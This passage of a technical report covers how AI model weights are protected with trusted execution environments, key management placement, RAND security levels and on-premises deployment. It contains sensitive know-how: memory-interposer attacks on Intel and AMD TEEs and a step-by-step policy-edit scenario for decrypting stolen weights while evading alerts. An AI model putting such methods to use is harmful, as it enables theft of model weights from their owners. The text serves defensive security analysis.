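| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Interposer costing under 50 euros | Gives a backdoored AMD machine a valid report |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Setup costing under $1,000 | Exposes the Intel key that certifies report-signing keys |
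| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | One brief visit and $159 of parts | Gives a rogue TDX machine a valid report |
| Shen and Qin (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan | Control of host software and firmware | Exposes the root seed behind all report-signing keys |
| Mior (2026) | AMD EPYC, tested on Zen 5 | Control of hypervisor, BIOS and a device | Gives a rogue AMD machine a valid report |

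### The vendors' reply and three attackers

Intel and AMD reply that physical attacks are outside the threat models for these products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail for that reason. Intel points to a 2021 publication that described the limits of its memory encryption, which does not stop someone with physical access from altering or replaying data. The companies were open about these limits, but buyers also use TEEs to keep data from the infrastructure operator, which has physical access to every server.

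A **remote intruder** can't insert an interposer into a server in someone else's data center. Software attacks such as Mior remain possible, but AMD treats those as its responsibility and issues fixes. The larger gap is that an intruder could buy a server, extract its key at home, where the model provider's guards can't intervene, and then use that key with stolen credentials to request a DEK.

A data-center insider can install a DDRop interposer in minutes and run the rest of the attack through software. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), earlier DDR5 interposers were easier to notice because they used bulky equipment and slowed the memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention tampering during shipping and access compelled by law enforcement. The attacker must control the host's software too, so an operator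 can make the attack harder by preventing the technicians who handle memory modules from administering the hypervisor.

A **customer who owns the machine** has both kinds of access, unlimited time and nobody else around to notice a slow memory bus. If a model provider is trying to protect its weights from such a customer, the vendors' exclusion covers the attack it is worried about. The provider should then treat the TEE as only making theft harder. The published attacks require up to about $1,000 in equipment and considerable skill.

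### Weights in GPU memory and between GPUs

Even when the attestation report is truthful, the weights remain exposed after the key is released. The server decrypts them and keeps them in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for as long as the service runs. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that NVIDIA's confidential GPUs control access to this memory but do not encrypt it, because decrypting the weights for every calculation would be too slow. An attacker who bypassed the GPU's firmware or probed the hardware could therefore read them. Probing HBM should be harder than tapping a DDR5 module, since HBM is built into the same package as the GPU, with no slot for an interposer.

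Data also moves between GPUs over links such as NVLink. NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts these links and PCIe, which connects the CPU to the GPU, if the GPUs belong to the same protected group. To show the risk without this protection, Jain and colleagues cite Hermes, an earlier attack that reconstructed a neural network without loss from PCIe traffic alone.

An attacker might obtain a model's raw bytes from any of three positions: another machine or tenant on the same network, another tenant's GPU on the same high-speed links, or physical access to the server. Common serving software makes the bytes easy to interpret because it stores weights in large continuous blocks and reads them in a predictable order.

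CloakLM shuffles a model's weights within and between layers and scatters them across physical memory, so a thief who copies the memory gets them in scrambled order. It also shapes PCIe traffic to slow extraction. The serving software keeps a map of the true layout, so the model still runs at close to normal speed.

CloakLM's stated goal is "cost imposition, not secrecy". All the weight values remain in plaintext, and a thief might reassemble some of them from statistical patterns. The layout map must also be kept secret, much like a key, but anyone who controls the host's operating system can read it. CloakLM is therefore most useful as an extra layer, or on hardware without a confidential mode. Jain and colleagues say that most inference runs without confidential computing and cite a delay of about 10–20% as an obstacle. For large models with tuned software, the tests in the previous section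 found performance losses of only a few percent, so the slowdown is a weaker reason to leave the protection off.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, compare current AI chips with what they consider necessary to resist the most capable states. They find that memory isolation and code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on the CPU's TEE, so an attack that defeats TDX or SEV-SNP can also undermine the GPU's protection. The draft standard calls for chips that can deny the host access on their own, decrypt data only internally, and re-encrypt it before it leaves the chip.

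It also notes that better isolation wouldn't stop an attacker from sending weights out by combining individually authorized operations, such as copying a block of memory and returning a result. Current chips have no mechanism to prevent this. One remedy is to allow only larger, fixed programs that reviewers have checked for such combinations, which makes the software more complex but doesn't require new hardware.

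### Checking which machine is asking

A release policy can name particular machines as well as approved software:

```
chip_id is in approved_machines
```

Checking where a machine is or who controls it stops an attacker from using a key taken from a server in a garage. Chuang and colleagues recommend restricting secrets to specific processors in physically secure places, or at least verifying that the hardware is in a trusted cloud. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes tying a virtual machine's proof to a known data center, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) has an organization endorse its own machines. Intel suggests that companies use platform certificates to show which machines they control.

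Checking a machine's identity also matters for ordinary connections. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a widely used way to combine attestation with TLS. An attacker could divert a connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one because the protocol checked the server's software but not its location. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

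A list of chips only helps if those chips are physically secure. The model provider usually has to get the list from the infrastructure operator, and an insider could tamper with a listed machine. Guarded facilities reduce that risk through restricted access, two-person rules and inspection of new hardware for planted devices. They also require some of the trust in the operator that TEEs were supposed to remove. For a model in a large cloud, using both a chip list and a guarded facility is reasonable today, because an outsider then has to get into the building and an insider has to evade its controls.

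### Revocation and better hardware

A chip maker can revoke a processor's certificate only after someone discovers that its key has leaked, and the chip still works normally after an attacker copies the key. A provider might notice if one chip appeared to send requests from two places. DDRop and Mior don't involve a stolen key, so a chip maker would have to learn that someone had misused the machine before revoking its certificate. A provider worried about the Milan attack can refuse reports from that whole generation of processors.

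Better memory encryption would address the cause of the interposer attacks. Intel's earlier SGX processors for PCs included a value *v* that changed with every write:

*C = Enc(K, a, v, P)*

Repeated data then produces different ciphertexts, and the processor can detect old data if it keeps a protected record of the latest *v*. Keeping that record adds substantial overhead when the memory is large. Chuang and colleagues say that Intel moved to the weaker design to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025) reports that Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned the stronger approach. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption on existing processors through an update, so a fix will require new chips.

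Manufacturers could also make servers detect or resist tampering, as the better HSMs do. The SL5 draft asks for this protection around an AI chip's computing cores and memory. On November 12, 2026, AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. Those chips are for devices outside data centers, not for the servers and GPUs that run large models. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such features take years to develop and urge AI companies to press chip makers for them while new designs are still early.

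## Who holds the keys to model weights in the cloud

A key broker releases a data encryption key (DEK) to any machine that satisfies its policy, so anyone who can change the policy can choose which machines get the key. In a cloud deployment, that person may work for the model provider or the cloud company, depending on where the key management service (KMS) runs.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three options for the key management service (KMS): the cloud company's own, a separate one that the model provider operates elsewhere, and one inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) that runs the model. Each option gives different powers to the model provider's staff who manage its cloud account and to the cloud company's staff who run the underlying systems.

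### The cloud company's own KMS

The most convenient choice is to create the key encryption key (KEK) in the key management service (KMS) of the cloud that hosts the model. That service may already be able to verify the cloud's own trusted execution environments (TEEs). The cloud company stores the KEK, and the approved serving software uses it to unwrap the data encryption key (DEK). The model provider's key administrators set the rules for using the KEK and can destroy it.

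Pattern Labs and Anthropic argue that this arrangement cannot keep the weights from the cloud company. The company has physical access to the KMS and can reach it over its own network, so it could bypass the model provider's policy and decrypt the weights. Cloud companies try to prevent this with hardware security modules (HSMs) and strict limits on their own staff. But an HSM that never reveals a KEK can still unwrap a DEK for the wrong caller if someone has corrupted the software that checks the policy. The model provider has to rely on audits and contracts for assurance that this software has not been corrupted.

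### How one policy edit exposes the weights

An attacker may not need to compromise the cloud company at all. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the attacker takes over a model provider's administrator account on AWS and then does the following:

1. The attacker searches the account's storage and finds the encrypted weights.
2. The attacker finds the KMS key that protects them.
3. The attacker edits the key's policy to give themselves permission to decrypt.
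4. The attacker asks the KMS to unwrap the DEK, then decrypts the weights.

In pseudocode, the edit adds one line:

```
existing rule:  allow decrypt if enclave_image = approved_hash
added rule:     allow decrypt if caller = attacker
```

The enclave, the attestation check and the HSM still work correctly, but the attacker can run the last step on an ordinary computer because the new rule doesn't require attestation. The attacker could get initial access through a phishing email, an infected laptop, a leaked access token or a recruited employee.

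The KMS logs the policy edit and the unwrap request, but an alert may come too late. Copying 2 terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 27 minutes, which gives staff time to interrupt it. A careful attacker would therefore copy the encrypted files first, when the download looks less alarming, and edit the policy last, because fetching the 32-byte DEK then takes only one request.

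The provider can make this harder by keeping the KEK and the weights in separate cloud accounts with different administrators, and by requiring a second person to approve policy changes. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) suggests waiting at least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to software that accesses the weights, so that colleagues have time to block it. The same delay would suit policy changes that widen access to a key. Changes that remove access should take effect immediately, because the provider may need to shut out a vulnerable serving image.

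### A KMS that the model provider runs elsewhere

The provider can instead run its own KMS on its own premises or with a different cloud company. The provider then stores the KEK, sets the rules for using it and can destroy it. The serving software in the host's cloud can use the KEK only by sending a request that passes the provider's checks.

An attacker who takes over the provider's account at the hosting cloud, or a dishonest employee of the hosting company, can copy the encrypted weights or shut down the service but cannot edit the key policy from there. Either could still try the attacks on TEEs described in earlier sections, such as starting an old image that the policy still accepts.

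With this placement, a break-in at the hosting cloud is no longer enough for an attacker to edit the KMS policy, provided that the cloud and the separate KMS don't share administrators or passwords. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that the placement eliminates the risk of policy edits by an attacker, but that is too strong, because an attacker who takes over a KMS administrator's account can still edit the policy.

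The provider also takes on work that the cloud company would otherwise do. It has to protect the stored keys, secure a connection that crosses an outside network, and verify attestation reports. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that protecting the keys and verifying the reports may both be difficult to engineer. A small company may make a mistake that creates a greater risk than the cloud employee it wanted to guard against. If the separate KMS goes offline, servers that restart cannot load the model.

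### A KMS inside the TEE

A key management service inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) generates the key-encryption key, which never leaves the TEE. Neither the cloud company nor the model provider has a copy, and neither can log in to an outside service and change its policy. A compromised cloud administrator can stop the TEE but cannot request the key from it unless the TEE's software allows it.

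Whoever approves that software gains the power to change the rules. If the TEE is designed to pass its KEK to a newer version of the software, anyone who can sign a malicious version can obtain the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the model provider and infrastructure operator share ownership of the program's source code, or publish it, so each can check that it doesn't leak the other's secrets.

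Some trusted execution environments (TEEs) built on virtual machines have no permanent storage of their own and no private source of random numbers that would let them recreate a key after a restart. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key encryption key (KEK) in the encrypted memory of a TEE that never shuts down. The infrastructure operator could then destroy the key by switching off the machine, and a power failure could destroy it by accident. A provider could run several such TEEs that copy the key to one another, but each TEE would have to verify the recipient before sending the key.

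### Renting machines

Many model providers rent servers and run their own inference service on them. These providers can choose any of the three placements, and they decide which software may receive the DEK. The cloud company supplies the processors, the hypervisor and the building.

Even if the cloud company's staff cannot log in to a rented server, they may be able to manage it from outside. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish the programs and data on a machine from its control plane, the administrative tools that can shut it down, duplicate it or change its security settings. AWS designed its Nitro servers to give its operators no access to customers' machines, and put that promise in its service terms. NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023, but customers would find it hard to check the promise themselves.

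In Anthropic's design for confidential inference, a keyserver would act as the key broker. Anthropic said it would rely on its compute providers to secure the data centers and hypervisors, because the features needed to share encrypted memory with AI chips were not yet well established. It was also exploring keyservers run by independent parties that would check the code themselves. An outside keyserver could withhold a key even if Anthropic's staff approved the request, which would give customers stronger assurance than a promise from Anthropic alone.

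### Selling access through a cloud company's platform

On a model platform such as Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry, the cloud company sells access to models through its own service. The company that trained a model may no longer control the copy that customers use.

According to Amazon's Bedrock documentation, Amazon keeps a deployment account for each model provider in each region where it offers the service. After a provider delivers a model, Amazon copies the provider's software into that account. The Bedrock team owns and operates the account. Providers cannot access it, so they cannot see customers' prompts or Bedrock's logs.

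This protects customers from the model provider, but it requires the provider to trust Amazon with its weights. The description omits who controls the KEK for the deployed copy and whether the provider could revoke it. Since Amazon runs the account, it is safest to assume that Amazon has all four custody powers there. In late 2025 Amazon described Mantle, a newer inference system for Bedrock that gives its operators no technical means of reaching customer data. Amazon said the parts of Mantle that handle weights run on machines with signed attestation. That would limit what individual employees can do, but Amazon still chooses the software the machines run.

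Google's documentation describes Claude and other partner models as managed services that customers call without setting up servers. Customers can infer from this that they never receive the weights, but not whether Google or the model's developer controls the key.

Custody of model weights in Microsoft's Foundry catalog has varied by model. Microsoft says in its documentation that it hosts OpenAI's models in its own Azure environment, separately from services that OpenAI runs, such as ChatGPT. When Claude joined the catalog in November 2025, Anthropic said in its documentation that the model ran on Anthropic's infrastructure and that Azure handled access and billing.

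A model provider that wants to keep control of its weights on such a platform has to negotiate for it. The contract could specify who can copy the weights, who can change the key policy and how quickly the cloud company must delete its copy when the agreement ends. The provider could also ask for attestation evidence from the servers, though the cloud company may be unwilling to let an outsider approve every software update.

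### What RAND asks for at each security level

The control a provider should demand depends on which attackers it wants to stop. RAND defines five security levels for weights. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop most professional hackers who attack opportunistically. SL3 covers criminal syndicates and dishonest employees. SL4 should withstand most standard operations by leading state-backed groups. SL5 should withstand most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights keeps the same scale for weights but renames the levels WSL1 to WSL5.

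At security level 2 (SL2), RAND asks organizations to keep every key in a key management system. At SL3, machines that store weights or their keys must not be shared with other organizations, as cloud servers commonly are. RAND also says that no third-party service should have access to the weights. A literal reading of that rule excludes platforms where the cloud company runs the model, although RAND accepts dedicated cloud networks for storage.

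SL4 requires the weights to be kept in a protected setup that is physically separate from other systems. RAND suspects that standard cloud service cannot provide this, though a more specialized service might. The cloud company would at least have to put the provider's hardware in a separate room.

SL4 requires the TEE to generate the key for the weights and be the only place that stores it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that SL4 and SL5 effectively require a KMS inside the TEE. RAND also wants the TEE to resist physical attack, and noted in 2024 that confidential computing on graphics processors did not resist it. Intel and AMD still exclude physical attacks from those their server TEEs are designed to stop, so a provider cannot fully meet this requirement by renting today's confidential servers. RAND asks for confidential computing only "when available", which leaves room for a partial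 version in the meantime.

At SL5, RAND calls for an irrecoverable key policy. If the organization loses a key, nobody can recover the data, and no senior employee can request an exception. This prevents an attacker from using a recovery system as a back door. It also means a mistake could destroy the only copy of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. RAND accepts that risk and ranks the security of the weights well above availability at this level.

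For models in use, RAND proposes a new type of HSM that stores the weights as well as the key. The device would perform inference and limited fine-tuning but have no command for exporting the weights. RAND compares it with the devices that guard the most important keys for website certificates. In 2024, RAND knew of no working example, and it did not say how a company would copy a model from one device to another to serve more users. It also asks for a tamper-proof enclosure that meets "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", but that standard has only four levels, so a buyer would have to follow RAND's other suggestion and ask national security agencies for specialized guidance.

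### Keeping weights from the model provider's own staff

RAND proposes that even the company that owns a model should lack direct access to its weights, as do Pattern Labs and Anthropic. An attacker who steals an employee's login gains that employee's access, so giving employees less access can reduce the danger from both outsiders and insiders.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a model at SL4 or SL5 may need this protection from the start of training. The most thorough method is to train the model inside a TEE and encrypt it there, so that no unencrypted copy exists outside it. Hardening the training servers and later destroying the unencrypted copy is cheaper, but employees could still reach the weights during training.

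Researchers would work with the model through restricted commands. In RAND's examples, one command runs inputs through the model and returns the final layer's results, and another sends corrections back through the model, which is enough for some kinds of fine-tuning. Neither command returns the weights, but RAND warns that apparently harmless commands can leak them. For example, someone could repeatedly run a command that reads a single weight until they had them all.

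RAND would still let some people have broader access at SL3, with a limit for each type:

| Access at SL3 | Maximum number of people |
|---|---|
| Run any code on the weights, with a limit on output | 100 |
| Work directly with the weights on an isolated network | 50 |
| Make copies of the weights | 20 |

Each full copy would also need approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless only a few dozen people had access, while others considered cutting access that far unnecessary or impractical. Restricting access also slows research, because popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work need to read the weights in full.

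The owner keeps indirect access to the weights under any of these designs, since its staff write and approve the code that runs on them. If one engineer can approve that code without anyone else, they can add a command that sends the weights out. Removing direct access therefore works only if the owner also requires several people to approve changes.

### The SL5 Standard's isolated enclaves

The draft SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which a nonprofit task force published in March 2026, turns some of RAND's goals into specific controls. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. This first draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chips, and does not set out a full key management policy.

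The draft requires two authorized people to approve sensitive operations. Each organization chooses which operations to include, with emphasis on those that involve protected models or their keys. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian who has passed the strictest level of vetting. The organization should enforce the rule technically, for example by splitting a secret so that neither person can use it alone. The draft presents the rule partly as a way to make up for weak vetting, because a private company cannot investigate its employees as thoroughly as a government can.

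If chip makers add the necessary hardware, a secure component inside each AI chip could store the keys for encrypted data and attestation, and the host computer could not read them. The host's administrators, including those at a cloud company, would then no longer hold the keys.

The weights would stay in "Weight Enclaves", which are isolated groups of machines within a network that has no outside connections. Each enclave must fit in one building and run only tested, signed software. Employees cannot write and run code interactively inside it. Staff would have to carry large files, such as models, between enclaves on encrypted physical media.

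A hardware limit on outgoing data is a last defense if someone obtains the key. The draft does not set a figure, but RAND suggests, as an example for SL4, limiting outgoing data to 5% of the weights' size per year. For a 2-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 3.2 kilobytes a second, so stealing the whole file would take 20 years. RAND warns that a thief might keep only 4 bits of each weight and still have a useful model. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, the theft would then take five years.

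The same limit would also restrict legitimate use. At roughly 4 bytes of text per token, 3.2 kilobytes a second allows about 800 tokens a second across the entire protected setup, far too few for a popular chatbot. RAND says the threshold needs more research, and its experts disagreed about whether such limits were practical. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave.

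Their design also has a narrower purpose than most cloud services. It covers training and internal use, especially by a company whose models do much of its AI research, and has no systems the public can reach. A company that followed the draft for its most dangerous model would need a different design, or a less sensitive model, to serve paying customers.

### What AI companies disclose about multi-person control

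OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they require more than one person to approve some access to weights. In June 2024, OpenAI wrote that granting access to storage accounts with sensitive research weights required approval from multiple parties. When Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it listed two-party authorization for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls.

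Anthropic's confidential inference post describes a system it was building in which the trusted program that handles decrypted weights accepts only code signed by a secure build server. The server signs code after multiple engineers have reviewed it. Anthropic described the work as early research and did not say when Claude would run this way.

These statements show that both companies take the risk from a single employee seriously, but they do not specify how many people can approve access, whether an emergency procedure bypasses the rule, or whether editing a key policy needs a second person. A company could require two people to open the weights and still let one administrator change who may decrypt them. Outsiders would need an independent audit to rule that out.

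### Keeping the key service offline

Even with two-person approval, a key management service (KMS) that is always connected gives an intruder time to look for a flaw. For especially risky models with tightly controlled access, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline, or "cold", and connecting it only when a server needs to decrypt the weights. An attacker's request at any other time would fail, even with valid credentials.

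A server normally needs the key management service (KMS) only when it loads the model. Once the weights are in memory, the server can answer requests for weeks without contacting the KMS. But if it crashes while the KMS is offline, it cannot reload the weights.

Suppose a provider runs 1,000 servers and connects the KMS for one hour a day. If each server restarts once every 30 days at a random time, about 33 restart each day, and each waits 11 hours on average for the key. Around 15 servers, or 1.5% of them, would be idle at any moment, which the provider could cover with spare machines. But if a power failure stopped every server just after the KMS disconnected, the whole service would be down for 23 hours unless staff reconnected the KMS early. The provider would also have trouble adding servers during a surge in demand.

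If the key management service (KMS) is kept offline, staff could connect it whenever a server requests a key, but they would have to be available at all hours and able to recognize a false request. Connecting it automatically avoids the wait but loses much of the protection, because an attacker might trigger the connection by restarting a server. A provider that uses a cloud KMS can approximate an offline service by disabling the key encryption key (KEK) between model loads. Anyone who can re-enable the key can defeat this, including an attacker who has taken over an administrator's account.

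An offline KMS suits a model that a few approved users run on a schedule. A public chatbot's servers must be able to restart at any time, so its provider would benefit more from strict policy controls and good monitoring.

The table shows who holds the key under each arrangement. The row for cloud platforms applies when the cloud company controls the account that holds the model, as Amazon does with Bedrock.

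| Arrangement | Who stores the key | Who can use it | Who can change the rules | Who can destroy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company's KMS, in the model provider's account | Cloud company | Approved serving software | Provider's key administrators; the cloud company, if it bypasses its own controls | Provider's key administrators; the cloud company, in practice |
| Provider's own KMS, outside the hosting cloud | Model provider | Approved serving software | Provider's key administrators | Provider's key administrators |
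| KMS inside the TEE | The TEE | Software in the TEE | Whoever approves that software | Anyone who can switch off the TEE, if the key exists only in its memory |
| Model platform run by a cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company's serving software | Cloud company | Cloud company, for its own copy |
| RAND's proposed HSM for models (SL5) | The device | The device, for inference and limited fine-tuning | Nobody, for limits built into the hardware | Anyone who can destroy the device, with no recovery |
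| Weight Enclave in the draft SL5 Standard | Secure component in each AI chip | Signed software | Two authorized people, if the organization applies the rule to key policies | Two authorized people, if the organization applies the rule to key destruction |

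## Protecting a model on hardware the customer controls

A hospital may want a language model to read patient records but refuse to send those records to anyone else's computers. The model provider may refuse to hand over a readable copy of its weights. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its 2026 reference design describes the usual compromises. The hospital can call the model over the internet, which keeps the provider's weights secret but sends the records outside the hospital. Or it can run an open-weight model on its own servers, which keeps the records in the hospital but limits it to models whose owners don't keep the weights secret.

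Many organizations are in the hospital's position. NVIDIA reports that in May 2026 Dell, which sells servers for this purpose, cited its own survey finding that 67% of AI workloads run outside the cloud. Providers also have growing reasons to be careful. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* describes an Illinois law that will require large developers to guard their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorized access from January 1, 2027. A license can forbid the hospital to copy the weights, but it cannot physically stop anyone from copying a readable file.

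NVIDIA proposes delivering the model encrypted and running it in a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the hospital's own server. The server gets the key only after it passes attestation.

### NVIDIA's division of responsibilities

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns duties to seven parties. The table covers the version of the design that uses confidential virtual machines.

| Party | Controls | Trusted for | Must not have |
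|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, contents of the virtual machine image, key-release policy | Defining the approved software | Access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or logs |
| Customer, as data owner | Approved users, rules for handling and keeping data | Deciding what data enters and what the system may log | Readable weights, model keys, model internals |
| Infrastructure operator | Servers, firmware updates, network, storage | Keeping the service available and launching it correctly | Readable weights, model keys, decrypted memory |
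| Confidential computing software supplier | Attestation software and measurement tools | Correct measurements, patches and enforcement | Model keys, unless it also runs the key-release service |
| Application developer | User interface, prompt handling, authorization | Following the customer's data rules | Readable weights, model keys |
| Key-release authority | Reference values, release policy, KMS or HSM settings | Enforcing the policy and auditing releases | Administration of the servers, by default |
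| End user | Prompts and files | Submitting permitted inputs | Model internals, administrative control |

A hospital that runs the model in its own server room may fill four of these roles: data owner, infrastructure operator, application developer and employer of the end users. Keeping the hospital separate from whoever acts as key-release authority then protects the weights. NVIDIA keeps the same separation in its Kubernetes version, where the people who run the cluster should not also run key release.

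The hospital also faces a risk, because the model provider builds the image that reads the patient records. NVIDIA acknowledges that the design does not protect against a malicious image from the provider or an application that logs prompts. For sensitive work, NVIDIA suggests source-code review, outside audits or reproducible builds. The hospital, which controls the network, can also block every connection the image does not need.

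NVIDIA also excludes side channels, which reveal secrets through clues such as timing, and the physical attacks that a machine's owner can carry out in private. NVIDIA's claim in its introduction that the provider "retains exclusive control" of the weights on premises is therefore true only if the customer cannot or will not mount such an attack. A provider should also refuse AMD's Milan chips because of Shen and Qin's attack, although NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* lists them as supported.

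### A key service in the customer's building

In the implementation NVIDIA describes, the security company Fortanix supplies two programs. Confidential Computing Manager registers approved software and checks attestation, and Data Security Manager stores and releases the model keys. Fortanix can host both, or the customer can run them on its own premises.

A key service inside the hospital keeps working when the internet connection fails, and it lets the hospital block all outside traffic from the model's virtual machine. With a hosted service, the virtual machine needs an encrypted connection to the outside, and a malicious virtual machine image might hide patient data in that traffic. The hospital's firewall could show where the traffic went but not what it contained.

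A local key service puts the provider's keys within the customer's reach. Under NVIDIA's rule, the provider controls the policy for the model key, while the customer controls infrastructure and availability. The provider therefore needs an administrator account on a machine it does not own, and the hospital's staff must not be able to override that account. A staff member who could edit the policy or add to the list of approved measurements could have the key released to software that copies the weights. NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats its design does not stop.

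Even when the account settings are correct, someone who runs the underlying server might restore an old backup of the key service, including a policy that still accepts a vulnerable image. If the service keeps its keys in ordinary software, someone with full control of the server could copy them without changing the policy. An HSM that erases its keys when opened makes copying much harder, and a quorum with members from both organizations prevents either from changing the rules alone.

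| Location of key service | Who should administer the key policy | Main risk to the provider | Main risk to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's premises | Provider | A forged or misleading attestation report | Losing the model when the connection or the provider fails |
| Fortanix's hosted service | Provider | The same, plus a break-in at Fortanix | Losing the model when the connection or Fortanix fails |
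| Customer's premises | Provider, or a quorum drawn from both | Customer staff who bypass the policy or copy the keys | Losing the model if the provider lets its approval lapse |

The verifier has to compare the GPU's firmware with NVIDIA's reference values, so a site with no outside connection must store a copy of those values in advance. Its checks will not reflect later changes until somebody brings in a newer copy.

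NVIDIA's example configuration was validated on Dell PowerEdge XE7745 servers, each with eight GPUs that together have about 760 GiB (816 billion bytes) of memory. A trillion-parameter model stored at 2 bytes per parameter would not fit on one server, but a version compressed to 4 bits per parameter would. Remote login to the virtual machine is disabled, so the hospital's engineers have to diagnose faults from startup logs and health reports.

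### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing software, published an open format for the agreement between the two sides. Its chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, said that existing products protect the customer from the model, whereas this one "protects the model from the customer" (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

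A Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) is a file that identifies a particular set of weights and lists the conditions for unlocking them. These include the measurements of approved serving software and the kinds of hardware evidence required. Two parties sign it: the builder, who made the model, and the custodian, who runs the key-release service. Siddique explains the rest of the process in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*:

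1. The key broker's operator tells it in advance which manifest to trust. Otherwise, a caller could bring its own manifest with valid signatures from the wrong people.
2. When the serving software asks for the key, the broker sends a one-time challenge, checks the attestation evidence against the manifest's conditions, and encrypts the key so that only that software can read it.
3. The software must renew its authorization at set intervals. If it misses a renewal, it has to stop serving and wipe the key.

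Most of this standardizes the release protocol described earlier. The joint signature on the manifest is a useful addition because neither party can quietly rewrite the conditions. But it does not protect the broker. If the customer is the custodian, its administrators might alter the broker to skip the checks.

The provider cannot delete anything on the hospital's server, so it withdraws authorization by refusing the next renewal and relying on the approved software to shut itself down. Siddique notes that the software needs a suitable clock. If it took the time from the hospital's host system, the hospital could set the clock back and prolong an expired authorization. He also warns that a change of state in a Python program does not prove that memory in a production system has been wiped.

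OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers hosted by Azure and Google Cloud, and that two independent builds of its development kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. The cloud tests show that the protocol can work with genuine attestation hardware, but they provide little evidence about a machine in a customer's server room, where the owner can interfere with everything around the processor.

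All 91 checks in the public test suite use synthetic certificates, and none verifies a GPU's signature. The public example runs the broker and the serving software as one ordinary Python process with a placeholder key. When Siddique ran it, the broker released the placeholder for an approved measurement and withheld it for a changed one. That result confirms the decision logic, but a provider would still need to test the hardware it plans to use. Pogorelec also points out that the format does not detect reports forged with an extracted key.

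The specification had not reached version 1.0 in September. A provider could adopt its structure now, particularly the joint signature, but should expect the details to change.

### Gemini and Grok on customers' premises

Large AI companies have begun to offer proprietary models this way. In May 2026 NVIDIA announced that Gemini 3.0 was available in preview on Dell PowerEdge XE9780 servers through Google Distributed Cloud, which runs Google's services in other organizations' buildings. NVIDIA's confidential computing protects the model on Blackwell GPUs. Dell's *Choice Without Compromise* says the system also uses attestation and a secure BIOS. Techzine's *Dell announces AI Factory expansions at Dell Technologies World* identifies the model as Gemini 3 Flash.

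SpaceXAI said at the same event that it would bring its models to Dell's on-premises systems, and Dell lists Grok as one of those models. NVIDIA now presents the arrangement as a customer example. Another of its examples is Deepgram, which uses Fortanix's software to protect speech models in regulated workplaces.

NVIDIA's May announcement does not explain who can change the key-release policy for Gemini or Grok. A buyer should ask about this and about how long the model will keep running without contact with its provider.

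NVIDIA also offers a "confidential bare-metal" option, in which the model owner operates dedicated servers on the customer's premises and verifies them itself. The customer's administrators then no longer run the machines that hold the weights. But the customer's prompts pass through servers the model owner runs, so a customer such as a hospital would need evidence that the owner's staff can't read them.

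### Phones and other edge devices

Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) addresses this problem in vehicles, factories, shops and small devices. It recommends releasing a key only after checking the machine's attestation, since a genuine model can run on a compromised machine, and the origin of the model and related files, since an approved machine can load a poisoned model.

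Many phones and small computers lack a confidential GPU. Their main processor and AI accelerator share the same memory, so software that controls the operating system can read the model's weights from that memory. In *TESSERA*, Naskar (2026) showed this on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and similar machines. With administrator rights and no software exploit, he recovered every byte of the weights of three small models.

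Tessera is his design for a chip that would keep the weights encrypted in shared memory. It uses a chain of keys:

1. The manufacturer gives each device an RSA key pair and fuses the private key into the chip, where only a secure enclave can use it.
2. The developer encrypts the model with a random 256-bit AES key, *k*.
3. For each device, the developer wraps *k* together with a hash that identifies the approved app: *B = RSA-Encrypt(device public key, k ‖ app hash)*.
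4. When the app loads the model, the enclave unwraps *B* and checks the app's identity.
5. If the app matches, the enclave passes *k* over a private connection to a decryption engine beside the accelerator.
6. The engine decrypts the weights 64 bytes at a time, on their way into the accelerator's own small memory.

The developer can send every phone the same encrypted model and only has to make a separate *B* for each. But *k* is then the same on all of them, so someone who extracts it from one phone can decrypt every copy of the model.

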